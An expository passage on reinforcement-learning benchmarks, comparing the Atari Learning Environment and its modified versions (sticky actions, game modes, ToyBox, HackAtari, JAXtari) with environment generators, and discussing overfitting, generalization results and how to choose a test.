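The best-known fixed suite in reinforcement learning is the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), which Bellemare and colleagues released in 2013. It lets agents play dozens of games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s home console. The agent normally sees the screen, chooses joystick movements and earns the game's score as its reward. Researchers train a separate agent on each game using the same learning method, so the suite tests whether one method can master many different tasks. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes ALE as still the most widely used benchmark in the field.

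### The case for the Atari games

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) gives three reasons for using Atari games: they are varied enough to require general competence, people find them interesting and challenging, and an independent party developed them. The third reason matters because researchers who build a test for their own method can unintentionally favour it, whereas Atari's programmers could not have favoured any of today's algorithms. Generators rarely have this protection. Whiteson and colleagues, for example, openly designed theirs to suit the adaptive grid.

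Games made for people also have a natural reference score, that of a human player. Researchers can rescale results so that 0 is random play and 1 is the human score. DQN, which uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action, became famous in 2015 for reaching human level on a large share of the games. Later agents beat the human scores on all of them, as Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) note in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*. Generated benchmarks can have human scores too, as Crafter and AndroidWorld do, but researchers may have to collect new ones whenever the parameter ranges change.

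Reusing published results saves a lot of computation. A standard training run lasts 200 million frames per game, or about 38 days of play. Machado and colleagues trained DQN five times on each of 60 games, more than 30 years of play in total, and published the scores, so others can compare a new method with DQN without repeating those runs.

A fixed suite also removes the noise that comes from drawing only n environments from a generator, which is the B/n term in the squared error, as long as everyone uses the same games and makes claims only about those games. The results then provide no evidence about other games.

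Using the same games has not made results from different years fully comparable. Machado and colleagues found that some researchers ended a training episode when the agent lost a life and others only when the game was over. Some measured training in episodes and others in frames, and some reported the best policy from the whole run instead of the final one. Bellemare and colleagues originally tuned their methods on five games and tested them on the rest, but later researchers sometimes tuned on the whole suite or even on each game separately. With only 60 games, this risks overfitting the suite.

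### Random repeats and alternative modes

The original ALE was deterministic, so the same actions always led to the same outcome. The program Brute exploited this by recording the sequences it had tried and repeating the best one with occasional random changes. Machado and colleagues responded with sticky actions, and recommended a 25% chance of repeating the previous action at each frame. Agents usually hold each choice for four frames, so the chance that a choice never takes effect is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. The table shows average scores after 50 million frames.

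| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Sticky actions ruined Brute's performance but barely affected that of DQN, which reacts to the screen. This doesn't rule out memorisation by DQN, because the maze experiments of 2018 showed that an agent can react to the screen and still have memorised its levels.

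The same update to the ALE let researchers select the alternative modes and difficulty settings that Atari built into many of its games. This gives 414 versions of 48 games, or fewer than nine per game on average. The console had very little memory, so the versions of a game could not differ much. Together, the versions are therefore something like a very small generator whose variations nobody designed with algorithms in mind.

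In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) trained DQN on the default version of four games for 50 million frames and then tested it on other versions. The table compares its average scores with those of agents trained on the changed version and those of a program that always takes the same action.

| Game | Change | Trained on default | Trained on changed version | Best single action |
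| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | Some cars vary their speed | 15.8 | 29.9 | 7.5 |
| Freeway | More and faster traffic, including buses | 0.2 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Hero | Starts at level 5 | 82 | 1,425 | 76 |
| Breakout | Bricks are invisible until hit | 43.4 | 67.6 | 1.8 |
| Space Invaders | Shields move from side to side | 259 | 754 | 193 |

Some of these versions are harder than the default, but the agents trained on them faced the same difficulty and usually did much better than the agents trained on the default. In Freeway, where the player guides a chicken across a road, the agent trained on the default version was tested with heavier traffic and scored far below a program that repeats a single move.

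As the agent trained on the default version of Freeway, its test score on versions with heavier traffic rose at first and then fell. Switching off parts of the network during training and penalising large weights raised the score in heavy traffic from 0.2 to 5.8, but this helped less reliably in the other games.

The agents had still learned something that helped with later training. Farebrother and colleagues trained networks that had used those two measures for another 50 million frames in heavy traffic, where they reached 25.4. Agents trained only on that version, for 100 million frames, averaged 7.5. Testing the finished policy without further training would miss this benefit.

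### Editing the games

Atari's modes are limited to the changes its programmers chose. For *ToyBox*, Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) rewrote games from scratch so that a researcher can pause a game, edit its state and resume it. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes three such games: Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. A good way to score is to dig a tunnel through the wall, so that the ball gets trapped behind it and destroys many bricks quickly. The developers of DQN had suggested that a strong agent was learning this strategy, and Foley and colleagues used their version of the game to test this popular claim. They set up nearly finished tunnels all over the wall, each blocked by one brick, and measured how long an agent took to hit that brick. Wherever the tunnel was, their two PPO agents sent the ball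 to their usual places, one favouring the right side of the screen and the other the central column.

The researchers rejected the claim for these agents, though testing two PPO agents can't establish what DQN had learned. The agents did better in a second test, in which the researchers launched the ball at angles all around the circle. Some of these angles may never have come up in training, but the agents coped with most of them. No one could have predicted either result from the stronger agent's average score in the ordinary game, which was 777 points out of a possible 864.

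Blüml and colleagues instead mostly made games easier. An agent that fails on a harder version may lack the skill, but that explanation is much less likely when the version is easier. In Pong, for example, the opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to work out where the ball is. One of their variations freezes the paddle whenever the ball is heading for the agent, which should not affect a player who is watching the ball. Their collection grew from 50 variations of 16 games in *HackAtari* (2024) to more than 224 variations of 33 games in 2025.

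About 130 people each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played a changed version. On average, people improved on 13 of the games. The trained agents did much worse on most of the changed versions, and even IMPALA, the most robust of the ordinary deep-learning agents, lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15.

The comparison probably overstates the difference. The researchers picked variations that most agents already did badly on and that they expected people to handle. People also played the changed version last every time, after the most practice. In a broader test on 17 games, every type of agent did worse on the variations, but IMPALA still averaged above the human expert level. The experiments are strong evidence that many agents rely on accidental features of a game, but weaker evidence of how often such failures happen.

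In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors, where PPO can train for 100 million steps in under an hour. They trained agents on the original rules and tested them on modified ones. In experiments on 15 games, PPO agents performed worse under most of the modifications, including ones that simplified the game. Learning curves in the new games broadly resemble those in the ALE, but small differences in timing or collisions remain. New JAXtari scores are therefore not directly comparable with old ALE scores, which loses part of what made Atari attractive as a benchmark.

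### Objections to generators

The Atari experiments support the original argument against relying on a single environment. Generators also supply new tasks for testing language models whose training data may include the old ones. They can offer things that Atari can't, such as the known best possible score in Kalyanakrishnan and Stone's grid.

Researchers can overfit to a generator too. Blüml and colleagues warn that this may happen to their own variations as they become popular. The usual reply is that tuning to a generator does no harm if its range matches the intended use, and that an evaluator can always draw new instances or widen the range. This works well against memorising instances, but it doesn't help with features that every instance shares, such as the coin at the end of every CoinRun level, until somebody notices them and starts varying them.

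Invented variation may also bear little resemblance to variation in the real world. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone accepted this and saw their grid as a complement to tests on realistic problems. A designer can reduce the problem by basing the parameter ranges on data. The houses in Building2Building follow the statistics of Québec's housing stock, and Taboga and colleagues point to an earlier study in which policies trained in the same simulator worked in real buildings. The simulator had been calibrated for that study, so the result supports the simulator's physics more than the choice of buildings. Atari has no advantage here, since its games do not represent any practical task.

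A third complaint is that the choice of distribution can determine which method ranks first, as it did in the three-pole example. A fixed suite involves the same choice. An average over 60 games gives each game equal weight for no particular reason, and Castro found that different subsets of Atari games can produce different rankings. With a generator, the weights are at least explicit, and other researchers can change them. Kalyanakrishnan and Stone avoided a single ranking. They wanted to work towards a "field guide" that practitioners could use to match methods to kinds of problem.

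Delfosse and colleagues object that benchmarks such as Procgen measure robustness without isolating what an agent has wrongly assumed. This is a fair criticism of generators that accept only a seed, but exposing their parameters largely solves the problem, as KAGE-Bench does for visual changes. The original ALE was no better at isolating such assumptions, because its games were closed programs that researchers could hardly alter.

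Unrestricted editing creates another difficulty because some edits change the goal or the best policy. For instance, JAXtari can turn a bonus into a penalty. Delfosse and colleagues recommend reporting changes to the visuals, the physics and the rewards separately, and distinguishing easier versions from harder ones.

### Are general methods the wrong aim?

*Why (PO)MDPs Lose for Spatial Tasks and What to Do About It* (Lane and Smart, 2005) made the more basic objection that the standard models of reinforcement learning are "so general as to be nearly useless in many cases of practical interest". It proposed dividing the field into branches that each study a special case and take advantage of its properties. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel similarly compared the idea of a general learning process in the brain to that of a general-purpose sense organ. On this view, a test that rewards methods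 for coping with every kind of environment encourages the wrong research.

Whiteson and colleagues replied that a generator can be as narrow as its designer likes. For example, a method that controls heating well can succeed on a generator of single-zone houses even if it is useless in a maze. They hoped that generators would lead to more specialised methods, because each generator defines exactly what a method has to handle. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) requires more generality, since the same method has to learn both table tennis and space battles.

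The reply successfully defends generators, but it answers only part of the objection. Lane and Smart were also criticising the mathematical model, and a list of MDPs doesn't specify what those MDPs have in common, so the designer has to give the learning method that information separately. Taboga and colleagues do this by providing a graph of each building's rooms and equipment, which a method can use to apply what it learned in one building to another with a different layout.

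### Choosing between them

According to Luo and colleagues, researchers often choose environments because they are popular rather than because they suit the question. The table matches some common purposes to types of test.

| Purpose | Suitable test | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compare a new method with published results | Fixed suite, with the same protocol | Years of tuning to the same tasks |
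| Compare agents with people | Fixed suite with human scores | A high score may come from a shortcut |
| Test one method on very different tasks | Varied fixed suite, or many generators | The ranking depends on which tasks are included |
| Detect memorised levels | Generator with separate training and test instances | Misses features that all instances share |
| Find out which feature causes a failure | Generator with exposed parameters, or edited versions of a fixed game | Edits may change the task itself |
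| Predict performance in one application | Generator with ranges taken from real data | Depends on how good the data are |
| Run a one-off contest | Secret instances from a generator | Needs a trusted organiser |

### Publishing a fixed sample

A researcher can combine the two approaches by generating a large set of instances once and publishing it with the generator. Taboga and colleagues did this with buildings because many studies of transfer between environments had used custom setups, often built for one method and hard for others to reproduce. Later researchers can test on the same buildings, compare two methods building by building and reuse published results.

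The published sample of environments has to be large. If a policy's true success rate varies between environments with variance B = 0.09, as in the earlier example, its average on 20 published environments will typically differ from its average over the whole generator by about 0.067, however many episodes it plays. With 1,000 environments, the typical difference is below 0.01. Comparisons between methods suffer less, because every method is tested on the same environments.

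Researchers will also tune their methods to a published sample, as they do to any fixed suite. But an evaluator can measure the effect by drawing a fresh sample from the same generator and retesting the leading methods. If their scores drop by more than chance would explain, the methods have overfitted the published instances. A similar check on Atari would require more games, and lower scores on those might only mean that the new games were harder.
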